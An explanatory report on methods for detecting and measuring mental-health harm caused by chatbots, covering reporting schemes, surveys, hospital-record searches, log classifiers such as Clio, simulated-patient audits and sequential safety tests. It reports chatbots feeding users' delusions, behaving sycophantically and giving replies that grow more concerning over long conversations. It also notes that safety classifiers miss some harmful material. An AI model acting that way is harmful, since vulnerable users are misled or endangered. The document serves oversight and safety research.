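The scheme accepts reports about software that counts as a medical device, which can include symptom checkers and mental health assessment tools, according to Pulse, a magazine for GPs. But Humphreys and colleagues cite unpublished research from 2024 in which only 14% of the public felt they knew even a little about the scheme. None of their own participants, including the health professionals, thought of it unprompted as the place to report a mental health app. The law firm Browne Jacobson, in *AI in healthcare*, says that many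 clinicians don't realise it covers AI-enabled devices.

In September 2026, a national commission on AI in healthcare recommended improving the scheme, according to HTN, a health technology news site. Bone (2026) reports in *Government accepts all 44 recommendations from regulation of AI in healthcare report* that the government accepted all the commission's recommendations on 6 October.

Whether this helps users in crisis depends on which products the improved scheme covers. Gardiner's research on AI tools for mental health found that every case of severe harm it identified came from general companion chatbots that people were using in ways their makers hadn't intended. These chatbots usually don't count as medical devices because they aren't sold for a medical purpose. A scheme limited to medical devices would collect reports about carefully labelled therapy apps but could miss the chatbots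 behind these cases. Au Yeung and colleagues' proposal would be most useful if it covered harm from any chatbot.

### Asking without waiting for a complaint

Asking people directly about side effects can reveal far more than waiting for them to complain, as the studies of antidepressants and sexual side effects found. Yet even researchers often fail to ask. The MHRA's *Report on Adverse Event (AE) reporting in digital mental health technologies (DMHTs)* (2025) cites a study in which only 26% of trials of digital mental health products reported adverse events in their main results.

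A company can schedule check-ins, for example by asking a random sample of users the same few questions every fortnight. "Has the chatbot harmed you?" is a poor opening question, because a user who has lost insight will say no and a worried one may start looking for harm. "How much has the chatbot helped you?" encourages people to report benefits. It is better to begin with facts, such as how many nights the user slept badly, whether she saw a friend and whether she missed any medication, and to ask about the chatbot afterwards. The company can then compare each answer with the same person's earlier ones. If it isn't sure whether a question's wording is leading, it can try two wordings on random halves of the sample and compare the answers.

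Each question also takes effort for a distressed person to answer. The check-in should be short and easy to skip, and it should never delay help for a user in crisis. Some participants in the British research pointed out that monitoring could worsen anxiety or paranoia, so it would need consent. A company that asks about suicidal thoughts also needs trained staff ready to respond when a user says yes.

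#### People who have left

Surveys of current users leave out everyone who quit because the product made them worse. Most participants in the British research said they would quit in that case, so former users are an obvious group to ask, but the participants expected that most former users would not reply.

Suppose 2,000 people stop using the support chatbot in a month and the company writes to all of them. Three hundred reply, and six of those (2%) say the chatbot made them worse. If the other 1,700 were harmed at the same rate, the total would be 40. But the worst affected may be too ill, ashamed or angry to answer.

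If the company obtained consent to contact users at sign-up, it can check by having a clinician phone 100 of the silent people, chosen at random. Suppose the clinician reaches 60 and six (10%) report harm. Applying that 10% to all 1,700 gives 170 harmed people, or 176 with the original six, which is more than four times the first estimate. With only six cases in the sample, the total could plausibly be anywhere from about 70 to 350. The calculation also assumes that the 40 people who didn't answer resemble the 60 who did. Some of the 40 may be in hospital or dead, in which case only a relative could tell the company.

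Former users can't stand in for current ones either, because someone who depends on the chatbot, or believes what it has told him, is likely to keep using it. Most of the teenagers in the British research hadn't given up apps on which they had experienced harm, and several who had deleted such apps later reinstalled them.

### Questions that hide individual answers

People may lie in a survey about anything shameful, even if they have some trust in the company. Randomized response, which the statistician Stanley Warner introduced in 1965, lets them answer without revealing whether the answer is about them, often by having them roll a die.

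Suppose the company wants to know how many users have stopped taking prescribed medication because of something the chatbot said. Each person rolls a die at home and tells nobody the result. Anyone who rolls a 1 must answer "yes", anyone who rolls a 6 must answer "no", and everyone else answers truthfully. If π is the true share who stopped their medication,

**share answering "yes" = 1/6 + (4/6) × π**

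If 400 of 2,000 people (20%) answer "yes", π = (0.20 − 0.167) ÷ 0.667 = 5%, or about 100 people. The company can't tell who they are. Only about one in five of the people who said "yes" has stopped their medication, because most of the others rolled a 1.

The die protects respondents but makes the estimate less precise. With 2,000 respondents, the 95% interval for the 5% runs from 2.4% to 7.6%. If everyone had answered a direct question honestly, it would have run from 4.0% to 6.0%. The company would need about 15,000 respondents to get that precision with the die.

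A list experiment conceals answers in another way. The company gives a random half of its respondents four harmless statements, such as "I used the chatbot at a weekend", and asks how many are true of them, but not which. The other half get the same four plus "I stopped taking medication because of something the chatbot said". If the first group averages 1.80 and the second 1.85, about 5% have stopped for that reason. This is easier for tired people because there is no die to explain, but the harmless statements add a lot of random variation. The company also has to choose them carefully, because someone for whom all five are true reveals that she stopped her medication when she answers "five".

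The table compares the methods for 2,000 respondents and a true share of 5%, with an assumed standard deviation of 0.9 for the counts in the list experiment.

| Method | Expected estimate | Typical 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Direct question, everyone honest | 5% | 4.0–6.0% |
| Direct question, half of those affected deny it | 2.5% | 1.8–3.2% |
| Randomized response, everyone follows the rules | 5% | 2.4–7.6% |
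| List experiment, everyone honest | 5% | 0–13% |

If half of the affected people would deny it when asked directly, the direct question gives a precise but wrong estimate, and using the die is worth the random error it adds. In a survey of 200 people, however, that error would be so large that the direct question would usually be more accurate, even with half of the affected people denying it.

Randomized response also fails if people break the rules. Someone who has taken every dose may not want to say "yes" just because he rolled a 1. If a tenth of the people who rolled a 1 said "no" instead, the estimate would fall from 5% to 2.5%, and if a fifth did, it would fall to zero. Distrustful or confused respondents are more likely to do this, so the company should try the instructions on a small group first.

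Neither method suits rare harms. Using the die to measure the harmful chatbot's rate of 1 in 200 to within a quarter of a percentage point would take about 195,000 respondents, but the chatbot has only 20,000 users a month. A company also shouldn't use either method to ask whether someone is in danger now, because it wouldn't know whom to help.

### When reports go up

A better reporting channel produces more reports, and a manager who doesn't expect this may conclude that the product has become more dangerous. Suppose the support chatbot causes 1,000 harms in a year and people report 2% of them, so the company receives 20 reports. The next year, a new form and training for clinicians raise the reporting rate to 6%, and a safer model cuts harms to 800. The company now receives 48 reports, more than twice as many, even though harm has fallen by a fifth. A manager whose bonus depends on keeping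 complaints low may remove the new form.

The company can measure the new form's effect by giving it to a random half of users for a few months before everyone gets it. The chatbot should harm both halves equally, so a difference in reports comes from the form or from chance. If the half with the old form sends 10 reports and the half with the new one sends 30, the new form has roughly tripled reporting. In that case, 48 reports on the new form would correspond to about 16 on the old, fewer than the previous year's 20.

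With counts this small, though, the true increase could be anywhere from about 1.5 to 6 times, so the 48 reports would equal between 8 and 32 on the old form. The company couldn't yet say whether harm had risen or fallen. It also couldn't measure the effect of training clinicians this way, because a trained doctor may report harm to users in either half. It would have to train a randomly chosen group of hospitals first and compare their reports with those from the other hospitals before training the rest.

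## Look for harm without waiting for a report

Better forms, visits to clinics and regular check-ins still depend on somebody choosing to answer. A man who believes that a chatbot has given him a secret mission may ignore every question the company sends. But even if he doesn't realise that anything is wrong, his illness may appear in a hospital's notes, and the company usually has his conversations. The company can also use software to simulate someone like him and see how the chatbot replies.

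### Health records

For *Potentially harmful consequences of artificial intelligence (AI) chatbot use among patients*, Olsen, Reinecke-Tellefsen and Østergaard searched psychiatric notes in Denmark for signs of chatbot harm. Petrova (2026) describes their method in *AI and mental health*. Staff at the psychiatric service of the Central Denmark Region wrote more than ten million notes on nearly 54,000 patients between September 2022 and June 2025. The researchers searched these notes for "chatbot", "ChatGPT" and twenty misspellings of "ChatGPT", which they got by asking ChatGPT.

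The search found 181 notes about 126 patients. Two of the researchers read the notes independently, settled their disagreements by discussion, and judged that chatbot use had potentially harmful consequences for 38 patients. The largest group was 11 patients whose delusions had worsened. Six cases involved suicidal thoughts or self-harm, and in five the patient had used a chatbot to fixate on calories, which made an eating disorder worse. Others involved mania, or compulsive use to relieve intrusive thoughts.

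Some uses recorded in the same notes seemed constructive. Thirty-two patients had used a chatbot to understand their symptoms, talk through problems or feel less lonely, and another 20 had used one to organise practical tasks.

Staff did not routinely ask about chatbots, so the notes mention one only if the subject came up and somebody wrote it down. We therefore can't conclude that chatbots harmed 0.07% of patients (38 of 54,000) or 30% of the patients who used them (38 of 126). The notes mention chatbot use for 0.23% of patients, whereas *Use of Generic Large Language Model Chatbots for Mental Health Issues*, a German study, cites surveys in which roughly 25% to 50% of people used chatbots for their mental health. That gap is large even considering that the surveys covered the general public or existing chatbot users, and that fewer people used chatbots in 2022 and 2023.

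Suppose only 10% of the Danish patients, or 5,400 people, had used a chatbot. The notes would have mentioned about one user in 43. If staff were equally likely to record harmful and harmless use, the 38 cases would represent about 1,600. Staff are probably more likely to mention a chatbot when something has gone wrong, so 1,600 is probably too high for this example, but nobody has measured by how much.

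The search also missed patients whose notes named only another company's chatbot, and it could not include people who never reached the psychiatric service. *The Parallel Consultation*, a literature review, points out that even when a patient mentions a chatbot, the psychiatrist may not learn what the patient told it. Sophie Rottenberg was seeing a therapist who didn't know she was suicidal, so the therapist's notes would probably have revealed nothing.

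At least 38 patients therefore had potentially harmful consequences alongside their chatbot use, but chatbots may have harmed fewer than 38, because some of these patients might have got worse anyway. Someone who is becoming manic, for example, may talk more to everyone, including a chatbot, so the illness can cause the heavy use. Aarhus University's *New research* says the study does not establish a direct causal link. It also reports a clear rise over time in notes about potentially harmful use, which Østergaard attributes partly to greater awareness among staff.

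#### Searching for the harm instead of the cause

Hospitals can use a trigger tool to search records for harm even if nobody has named the cause. The tool is a list of clues that often accompany harm, such as a dose of an antidote, a sudden fall in a patient's blood count or an unplanned return to surgery. Reviewers scan a sample of records for these clues and read further wherever they find one. A doctor then decides whether medical care harmed the patient. The American inspectors who tested hospitals' reporting systems also worked in two stages.

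Reviewers using a trigger tool start from signs of harm and look for the cause, the reverse of what the Danish researchers did. For chatbots, the triggers might include a first admission for psychosis, a return to hospital soon after discharge, or a patient abruptly stopping a medication that had been working. These triggers would pick up patients the Danish search missed. But most of those patients' notes wouldn't mention a chatbot, so a reviewer could not tell whether one had played a part.

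A trigger would therefore be more useful if it prompted staff to ask the patient and family about chatbots. If staff asked 300 patients and found 12 whose conversations appeared to have fed their delusions, the hospital could calculate a rate among those asked. The Danish researchers couldn't calculate a rate from their 38 patients because they didn't know how many had used a chatbot.

### Conversation logs

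A chatbot company has logs of what its product wrote, a kind of record that hospitals usually lack, but it may not have checked them for harm. According to the *New York Times* investigation, OpenAI did not see how many disturbing conversations were taking place in 2025. Its investigators were looking for fraud, foreign influence operations and child exploitation material.

People can read only a tiny fraction of the conversations. The Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes a very small group that could not keep up with the disturbing material in millions of messages. Companies therefore use classifiers, programs that sort conversations into categories. A company writes a description of, for example, the signs of psychosis, and a language model grades each conversation against it. Sharma and colleagues used this method to find conversations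 that could distort users' beliefs.

A classifier finds only the problems that somebody thought to describe. *Clio* (Tamkin, McCain et al., 2024) presents a system that Anthropic built partly to find problems nobody had anticipated. A language model summarizes each conversation, leaving out private details. The system groups conversations with similar summaries into clusters, and a model gives each cluster a title and description. Analysts see the clusters and their sizes but not the conversations.

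To protect privacy, Clio discards clusters that come from too few accounts or conversations, and another model removes any remaining descriptions that contain private information. In a test on 5,000 conversations, Anthropic found no private information in the final clusters. In another test, on 19,476 invented conversations whose subjects were known, Clio assigned 94% to the right category. Tamkin and colleagues estimated that Clio costs about $49 per 100,000 conversations, so most companies could afford something similar.

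The minimum cluster size protects individuals but can also hide harm to a small group. *CLIOPATRA* (2026), a paper on extracting private information from Clio's output, gives a cluster of fewer than 50 chats as an example of one the system would remove. Suppose the support chatbot feeds the delusions of 100 users in a month, with one conversation each. If Clio puts 40 under worries about family, 35 under trouble at work and 25 under religion, and no other conversations join them, all three clusters disappear. If enough other conversations join them, the clusters survive, but their titles may describe only ordinary concerns about family, work or religion.

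Tamkin and colleagues warn that Clio can't prove that a behaviour is absent and isn't suited to finding rare behaviours. When Anthropic uses Clio for safety enforcement, it turns off the minimum cluster size and the final privacy check, and authorised staff can trace results to individual accounts. A company that wants to find rare harms will probably have to weaken privacy protections in a similar way. If it does, it shouldn't promise users the stronger privacy of a version that reports only aggregate results.

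Reading each conversation separately can also hide gradual changes. *It Is the Journey, Not the Destination* describes users who drift towards delusions or a suicidal crisis over days or weeks. It also describes less obvious harms, such as lost sleep and withdrawal from other people, which can develop even when nothing "unsafe" appears in the text. To detect these changes, the company would have to compare the same user's conversations over time, which is more intrusive than grading a single conversation.

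#### Distress is not the same as harm

OpenAI's estimates from October 2025 are the best-known figures of this kind. Besides the weekly shares for suicidal planning (0.15%) and psychosis or mania (0.07%), OpenAI estimated that 0.15% of users showed potentially heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT. The three shares can't be added to get a total because some people appear in more than one group.

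OpenAI has since published more about its mental health work, but it has not updated the 2025 shares of users. OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (February 2026) reports more than 900 million weekly users and describes new tests that simulate long conversations. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (May 2026) says serious safety situations are rare but gives no number. Multiplying the 2025 shares by a newer user count gives a larger number of people, but doesn't show whether distress has become more or less common.

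These figures measure distress among users, not harm from the chatbot. Many people who call a crisis line are suicidal, but their calls aren't evidence that the line harmed them. ChatGPT may have persuaded some of the 0.15% to see a doctor, made others worse, and made no difference to the rest. A safer chatbot could also attract more people in distress, which would raise the percentage.

Grading the chatbot's replies is a more direct way to look for harm. OpenAI estimated that its October update reduced the rate of replies that fell short of its standards in real conversations by 65% for suicide and self-harm, and by about 80% for emotional reliance. But it did not publish the rates themselves, so the 65% reduction could be from 10% of replies to 3.5%, or from 1% to 0.35%. Graders also disagree about what a good reply is. OpenAI's clinical experts agreed with one another 71% to 77% of the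 time when they judged the same replies in its tests.

A bad reply in a chat log doesn't prove that the user was harmed. She may ignore it, or act on it days later without telling the chatbot. If she stops writing after a bad night, the log looks the same whether she recovered, went into hospital or died. To find out, the company has to ask her, her family or a clinician. Even then, it has to consider whether she would have got worse without the chatbot.

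#### Correcting for a classifier's mistakes

The share of conversations that a classifier flags can be badly wrong even as a measure of distress, depending on the classifier's sensitivity and specificity. Sensitivity is the share of conversations with real signs of distress that the classifier flags. Specificity is the share of conversations without such signs that it does not flag.

The flagged share is made up of correct flags and false ones:

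**flagged share = true share × sensitivity + (1 − true share) × (1 − specificity)**

Rearranging this gives the Rogan–Gladen formula, which Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published in 1978 for medical screening tests:

**true share = (flagged share + specificity − 1) ÷ (sensitivity + specificity − 1)**

Suppose a classifier flags 0.25% of conversations, with a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 99.9%. The true share is (0.0025 + 0.999 − 1) ÷ (0.8 + 0.999 − 1) = 0.0015 ÷ 0.799, or about 0.19%. If the specificity is 99.8% instead, the true share is only about 0.06%. A difference of a tenth of a percentage point has cut the estimate by two-thirds. The table shows what happens to a million conversations, of which the classifier flags 2,500:

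| Specificity | False flags | Correct flags | Conversations with real signs | True share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99.95% | 500 | 2,000 | 2,500 | 0.25% |
| 99.9% | 1,000 | 1,500 | 1,900 | 0.19% |
| 99.8% | 2,000 | 500 | 600 | 0.06% |
| 99.75% | 2,500 | 0 | 0 | 0% |

False flags matter so much because nearly all conversations are free of distress, and even a small error rate across that many conversations produces many mistakes. At an assumed specificity below 99.75%, the formula gives a negative share, so that assumption can't be right for these conversations.

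OpenAI acknowledges in a footnote that it has to tolerate some false flags to catch a useful share of unsafe conversations. It did not publish its classifiers' error rates alongside the estimates, so readers can't apply the formula to them. A classifier that wrongly flagged 7 in every 10,000 users could produce the 0.07% estimate for psychosis and mania even if no user had either. OpenAI may well have checked for this, since it calls its figures estimates rather than raw counts.

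A company needs a large test to distinguish a classifier with 99.9% specificity from one with 99.8%. Among 1,000 conversations without distress, the first makes about one false flag and the second about two, so the company can't tell them apart. With 20,000 such conversations, the expected numbers are 20 and 40, a large enough difference that the company usually can.

An easier way is to have clinicians read a random sample of the flagged conversations. If 240 of 400 (60%) show real signs of distress, the true share is 0.25% × 60% ÷ 80%, or again about 0.19%. The 95% interval is about 0.17% to 0.20%, assuming the 80% sensitivity is correct.

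Sensitivity is harder to measure, because the missed cases in this example, about 375 of them, are scattered among nearly a million unflagged conversations. That is about one in 2,700, so clinicians who read 2,000 unflagged conversations at random would find fewer than one missed case on average. The company could instead run the classifier on conversations shared by users who were harmed, or by their families. If the classifier flagged 40 out of 50, its sensitivity would be about 80%, with an interval of roughly 67% to 89%. But those are probably the more conspicuous cases, so the classifier may do worse on the rest.

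Anthropic used Clio to look for mistakes of this sort in its own safety classifiers. A second model scored each conversation in a random sample for how concerning it was, and the team looked for clusters where the scores and the classifiers' flags disagreed. Tamkin and colleagues found that the classifiers wrongly flagged people asking for help with their CVs and often missed sexually explicit material when the request was to translate it. The method treats the second model's scores as correct, so it can't reveal mistakes that both models make. The errors were concentrated in particular kinds of conversation, and a distress classifier could have the same weakness. For example, it might detect 80% of cases overall and 85% in English, but only 30% in a language that few users speak.

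### Simulated patients

A company can look for dangerous behaviour before anyone encounters it by having one language model play a vulnerable user and another grade the chatbot's replies. Weilnhammer, Hou and colleagues (2026) tested nine models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, xAI and Meta this way in *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior in mental health*, published in *Nature Medicine*.

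Three psychiatrists on the team wrote 30 profiles for simulated users by combining five vulnerabilities with six things a user might want, such as agreement with a distorted belief or approval for a risky plan. The vulnerabilities were depression, psychosis, mania, obsessive–compulsive disorder (OCD) and insecure attachment, which involves a strong fear of abandonment. Each simulated user talked to each chatbot three times, for a total of 810 conversations. The simulated user tried to provoke a failure, and the conversation ended when it judged that it had succeeded, or after ten exchanges.

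A grading model rated the chatbots from 1 to 10 on 13 kinds of risk. Scores for "concerning behaviour" were highest when the simulated user had psychosis or mania and lowest when the user had OCD. Simulated users without a mental health problem received less concerning replies to the same kinds of request. Newer models generally did better than older ones from the same company, except xAI's Grok models. Replies tended to become more concerning as a conversation went on, so a test of single replies would have missed much of the problem.

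Weilnhammer and colleagues then went back to the first seriously concerning reply in a conversation, replaced it with a safer one and let the conversation continue. The chatbot's next reply was less concerning than in an unchanged copy of the conversation, and a difference of about 0.4 points persisted over the next five exchanges. This is better evidence of what causes a chatbot to behave badly than logs usually provide, because the two copies were identical up to the replaced reply. However, the experiment didn't test what makes a person ill.

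#### How far to trust the scores

The team asked 27 clinicians to rate some of the exchanges. Individual clinicians' ratings correlated with the grading model's at 0.49, where 1 is perfect agreement. That is modest, but two clinicians rating the same exchange agreed even less, at 0.41. The grading model was therefore about as reliable as a single clinician, and a company that wanted to rely on the score for one reply would need several clinicians to read it.

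Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the lowest, and therefore best, average score at 1.02, followed by GPT-5 at 3.02. The simulated user and the main grader were also Claude models, so the team retested Claude Sonnet 4.5 with GPT-5 in both roles. Its score rose to 1.9. Weilnhammer and colleagues take this to rule out favouritism, since that is still lower than any other model's score. But they didn't retest the other models with GPT-5 in those roles, so how those models would have scored is unknown. The senior author works for Microsoft, which paid for the clinicians' ratings. Microsoft's Copilot was not among the nine models tested.

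The results don't show how often chatbots harm people. The University of Oxford, where some of the team work, warns against using them to estimate how common concerning conversations are in ordinary use, because the simulated users were trying to cause trouble. Weilnhammer and colleagues call their results a "risk floor" because 30 profiles can't cover the full variety of real patients. That is reasonable for the kinds of failure, since there are surely others, but not for their frequency, which could be much lower among real users.

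The team also tested the underlying models without the instructions, safety filters and memory that come with a consumer product. Filters might make the real product safer, while memory might make it more dangerous, as OpenAI found with sycophancy. Ten exchanges are also too few to reproduce six weeks of nightly conversation.

Simulated patients don't behave quite like real ones. Clinicians in the audit found most of the exchanges plausible and rated only 1% as clearly artificial. *Assessing Risks of Large Language Models in Mental Health Support* (2026) simulated patients with alcohol problems. Its raters agreed more strongly that the patients matched their written descriptions (average score 3.93) than that they could be mistaken for real people (3.47).

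A test can mislead even when its dialogue is realistic. BMJ (2026) reports that chatbots are much better at reaching the right diagnosis with AI-simulated patients than with real people, who leave out important symptoms and add irrelevant details. University of Oxford's *New study warns of risks in AI chatbots giving medical advice* (2026) describes a large study of the general public in which the chatbots tended to give inaccurate and inconsistent information. Simulated patients can therefore make a chatbot look safer than it is if they are cooperative, or more dangerous if they are hostile.

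A chatbot may still fail even if an audit finds no failures. The audit ran 90 conversations with each chatbot, three for each of 30 profiles. If a chatbot had failed in none of them, the rule of three would put the upper limit on its failure rate at about 1 in 30, and only for those profiles. The true uncertainty is larger because the three runs of each profile were similar.

Simulated patients are most useful for deciding what to search for in real conversations. If the support chatbot encourages a simulated manic user to spend his savings, the company can write a classifier for that behaviour and search its logs. If it finds 40 cases, it knows the chatbot does this to real users too, and clinicians can try to find out what happened to them.

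### The privacy objection

Some people tell a chatbot things they have told nobody else, and many of them probably assume that nobody will read the conversation. If the company says it scans conversations for signs of suicidal thinking, some users may write less openly or leave. They would then lose help they might not get anywhere else.

Scanning conversations for harm may discourage some people from confiding in a chatbot. In the Australian survey, worry about confidentiality was the most common reason young people gave for hiding suicidal thoughts from a professional. Tamkin and colleagues acknowledge that some users may find a system like Clio invasive and lose trust. Neither source measures how many people would stop confiding in a chatbot because of scanning, and the young Australians were thinking of a professional who knew who they were.

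Deterrence would also distort the results. If users with suicidal thoughts stopped mentioning them after the company announced its monitoring, the flagged share would fall and the chatbot would look safer. Secret monitoring would avoid this for a while, but it would wrong the users, and they would probably lose much more trust once they found out.

Users may care more about what happens after a conversation is flagged than about the flag itself. In 2025, OpenAI said it might report imminent threats against others to the police, but was not referring cases of self-harm, out of respect for users' privacy. A company could tell users just as plainly who might read a conversation and what that person could do about it.

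A company can also measure how common harm is without scanning every conversation. If clinicians found ten harmed users in a random sample of 2,000, the 95% interval for the harm rate would run from about 1 in 400 to 1 in 110, and it would be much the same whether the company had 20,000 users or 2 million. Clinicians would read the conversations of one user in ten for the support chatbot, but only one in a thousand for the larger company. Finding everyone who is currently in danger does require scanning every conversation. A company that wants to do both should explain them to users separately, because a user may accept one and not the other.

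Another reply is to aggregate the data. A company that only needs to know how common a problem is can show its analysts counts and general descriptions instead of names and messages. Clio shows that this is practical, though summaries can still leak private details. They also tend to hide small groups, so aggregation works better for common problems than for rare ones.

The most direct way to look for harm while respecting users' choices is to ask for their consent, as ChatGPT's Trusted Contact feature does. An adult user can name a friend or relative, who must accept the role. If OpenAI's software detects a serious risk of self-harm, ChatGPT tells the user that it may alert this person, and a trained reviewer looks at the case before any message is sent. The message gives the general reason for concern but doesn't include any of the conversation. The feature can't help someone who has nobody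 to name. Research that relies on consent has a similar gap, because the people who refuse may have the most to hide or fear.

Users also have to trust the company to publish what it finds, even if it looks bad, and outside researchers can help with this. Anthropic (2026) describes a trial in which groups from Stanford, Oxford and METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, each studied about 250,000 conversations from April and May 2026. They used Anthropic Insights (formerly Clio) and saw only categories and percentages. Anthropic could review their work for privacy, misuse, confidential information and accuracy, but could not otherwise control what they published. Imperial College London checked the privacy of the data.

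None of the three groups set out to measure harm to vulnerable users, although the Oxford group studied how people feel while using Claude. According to Anthropic's appendix, the sample also left out conversations from business customers and from products that other companies build on Claude, so it would not have included a support chatbot of that kind. Because nobody could read the conversations, a badly worded question could put them in the wrong categories without anyone noticing. The researchers had tested their questions on WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations, but some that worked well there gave misleading categories on Claude's data.

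Outsiders can also study WildChat without a company's help. But OpenAI warns that older public conversations may not reveal the same failures, or the same failure rates, as current private ones. To study a harm that affects one user in several hundred, outside researchers will probably need access to a sample of the company's own conversations, with clinicians reading some of them under strict confidentiality.

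The company can also measure how much its monitoring deters people. It could exempt a random half of new users from the sampling for three months and tell all new users truthfully whether they are exempt. It could then compare how many in each group keep using the chatbot, and ask both groups in an anonymous survey whether they have held anything back. If the two groups answer alike, the objection is much weaker for that product. If many more of the non-exempt users report holding back, the company should reduce the sampling or ask for consent first, and not treat a fall in flagged conversations as an improvement.

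## Decide when findings require action

A company that looks for harm among people in distress will probably find some, so it should decide before the data arrive which findings would make it change the product. Otherwise, a team that finds four harmed users can easily persuade itself to set the threshold at five. None of the tests OpenAI used to approve the GPT-4o update measured sycophancy, so when its testers had doubts, no test result could have required the company to stop.

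### Setting thresholds in advance

A single event can be serious enough to justify a review. If a user dies or is hospitalized, and the support chatbot's messages may have contributed, clinicians from outside the product team should read the conversations within a few days. The company shouldn't wait for a second death to confirm a pattern, even though one case can't establish a harm rate and the review may find that the chatbot played no part.

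Less dramatic harms need a threshold based on a rate. Suppose clinicians read the conversations of 2,000 randomly chosen users every month. The company considers a harm rate of 1 in 1,000 the best it can currently achieve and 1 in 200 unacceptable. On average, the clinicians would find two harmed users at the first rate and ten at the second. If the company withdraws the current version whenever they find six or more, it has a 1.7% chance of withdrawing a version with the lower rate and a 6.7% chance of keeping one with the higher rate. A threshold of eight would nearly eliminate false alarms, but the company would keep the worse version 22% of the time.

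Missing data should count as a failed check. Otherwise a company could pass every check by not collecting data. If the clinicians read only 300 of the 2,000 users' conversations, or if half of the test complaints never reach the safety log, the company doesn't know whether it has met its own standard. It could keep the service open but refuse to release a new version or admit new users until it has the data.

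Mengesha and colleagues offer a rule for deciding when data are too poor to use. If the top of an estimate's plausible range is more than 100 times the bottom, the analyst should decline to give an estimate and report that as a finding. The seven-step worksheet would fail this test because its high result was 128 times its low one.

### Why repeated looks raise false alarms

The 1.7% in the example is the chance of a false alarm in one month. With a new sample each month, the chance of at least one false alarm in a year is about 18%. The same problem arises when a company adds cases to a running total and tests the total at every meeting, because each test could produce a false alarm.

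Vaccine safety researchers use sequential tests to control this. The commonest is the maximised sequential probability ratio test, or MaxSPRT. At each look, it compares the cases observed so far (O) with the number expected if the product does no harm (E). If O is greater than E,

**score = O × ln(O ÷ E) − (O − E)**

where ln is the natural logarithm. If O is no greater than E, the score is zero. The researchers raise an alarm when the score exceeds a critical value, which they choose before they start. Schuemie, Bu and colleagues (2023), in *Adjusting for both sequential testing and systematic error in safety surveillance*, explain how to find it by simulation. A computer generates, say, a million surveillance periods in which the product is harmless and records the highest score in each. The critical value is the lowest one that no more than 5% of those highest scores exceed.

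Suppose several hospitals agree to tell the company every quarter how many of its consenting users they have admitted with psychosis. From earlier data, the company expects three admissions a quarter with no effect from its new version. One analyst tests the total each quarter as though it were the only test, and raises an alarm if a total that high would have less than a 5% chance of occurring if the new version made no difference. Another uses MaxSPRT with a critical value of 2.

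| Look | Admissions expected so far | Alarm level, separate tests | Alarm level, MaxSPRT |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | 3 | 7 | 8 |
| June | 6 | 11 | 12 |
| September | 9 | 15 | 16 |
| December | 12 | 19 | 20 |
| **Chance of a false alarm during the year** | | **8.9%** | **4.6%** |

Requiring one more admission to raise an alarm at each look roughly halves the chance of a false alarm, but it also slows the response to real harm. If the new version doubled admissions, the separate test would have a 39% chance of detecting this in March, compared with 26% for MaxSPRT.

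The company also has to freeze its data properly. *Robust Alpha Spending for Unstable Data* points out that these tests usually assume the data from earlier looks won't change. But a hospital may report a March admission in July, or a reviewer may reclassify an old case. Vaccine researchers often wait before they analyse a period's data. Those using the Vaccine Safety Datalink, an American network of health records, have waited 12 weeks, according to *Real-Time Pharmacovigilance* (Gandhi, Iannacone and colleagues, 2025), a review by Pfizer researchers.

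#### When the comparison itself is wrong

A sequential test corrects for chance but not for a bad estimate of the expected number. Schuemie and colleagues tested this with American health records from the 2009–2010 swine flu vaccination campaign. They chose 93 conditions that the vaccine could not plausibly cause, such as a bruised toe, and looked for a link every month for nine months. Ideally, about 5% of the conditions would have produced an alarm.

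Comparing vaccinated people with patients from the previous year gave a false alarm rate of 28.0%. MaxSPRT, which corrects for repeated testing, reduced the rate only to 18.3%. Adjusting for the typical error among the harmless conditions reduced it to 10.8%, and doing both reduced it to 5.4%. A second design compared each person's weeks after vaccination with the same person's other weeks, and its rate was 4.3% before any adjustment. The poor comparison group had therefore caused more false alarms than repeated testing.

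Such errors can also hide a known harm. Earlier trials had led the Datalink team to expect that an older whooping cough vaccine would cause more seizures than its replacement, but in the team's early tests it seemed to cause fewer. *Vaccine Safety Surveillance Systems* attributes this to strong trends over time in recorded seizures, most likely because data collection had improved.

The method has still proved useful. Gandhi and colleagues report that it detected extra seizures after a combined measles, mumps, rubella and chickenpox vaccine in 2005, which led doctors to give the chickenpox vaccine separately. In the same year, spontaneous reports of Guillain–Barré syndrome, a rare nerve disorder, increased after a new meningitis vaccine, but the rapid analysis found no association. Early data on the shingles vaccine Shingrix also suggested a fivefold risk of the syndrome, which later data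 from the same surveillance did not support.

Gandhi and colleagues found no study that had used this rapid method for anything except vaccines. They suggest that it suits vaccines because exposure is brief and the monitored harms appear soon afterwards. A chatbot that leaks private messages on the day of an update would fit that pattern. But if a chatbot reinforces a delusion over six weeks of nightly conversation, a company should expect sequential tests to detect the harm late, if at all.

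### Crises that would have happened anyway

With millions of users, some will have a crisis soon after a conversation by coincidence. A company that looks hard enough will find deaths it did nothing to cause, which is a serious objection to active surveillance. The company can address this by calculating beforehand how many such deaths to expect by chance.

The recent American suicide rate is close to 14 per 100,000 people a year. At that rate, about 1,400 of a chatbot's 10 million users would die by suicide in a year, or 27 a week, even if the chatbot had no effect on anyone. Newspapers could therefore report a death every day without showing that the chatbot was dangerous.

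But the background rate has to fit the users. At the general population's rate, about three of the support chatbot's 20,000 users would die by suicide each year. If people in distress have ten times the average risk, the expected number is 28. An analyst who used the general rate would mistake the users' existing risk for harm by the chatbot.

Vaccine researchers face the same difficulty even with a well-defined disease. In *The Expected Number of Background Disease Events during Mass Immunization in China*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2013) calculated that 7.71 cases of Guillain–Barré syndrome would occur by coincidence among 10 million people in the six weeks after vaccination. A later analysis of 48 publications, *Population-Based Incidence of Guillain-Barré Syndrome During Mass Immunization With Viral Vaccines* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2022), found a rate equivalent to about 31 cases,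 though this may include some that vaccines caused. A regulator who saw 20 cases would be alarmed if they expected 7.71 but reassured if they expected 31.

It also helps to estimate how many extra cases a real effect would cause. *Estimating background rates of Guillain-Barré Syndrome in Ontario* (Deeks, Lim and colleagues, 2011) estimates both the coincidental cases to expect during a flu vaccination campaign and the extra cases if the vaccine carried a risk. If the chatbot with 10 million users raised the risk of suicide by a tenth, it would add 140 deaths to the 1,400 expected anyway. Chance alone would rarely move the yearly total by more than about 75, so the company could detect the increase, provided that it knew the background rate to within a few per cent and could find the deaths.

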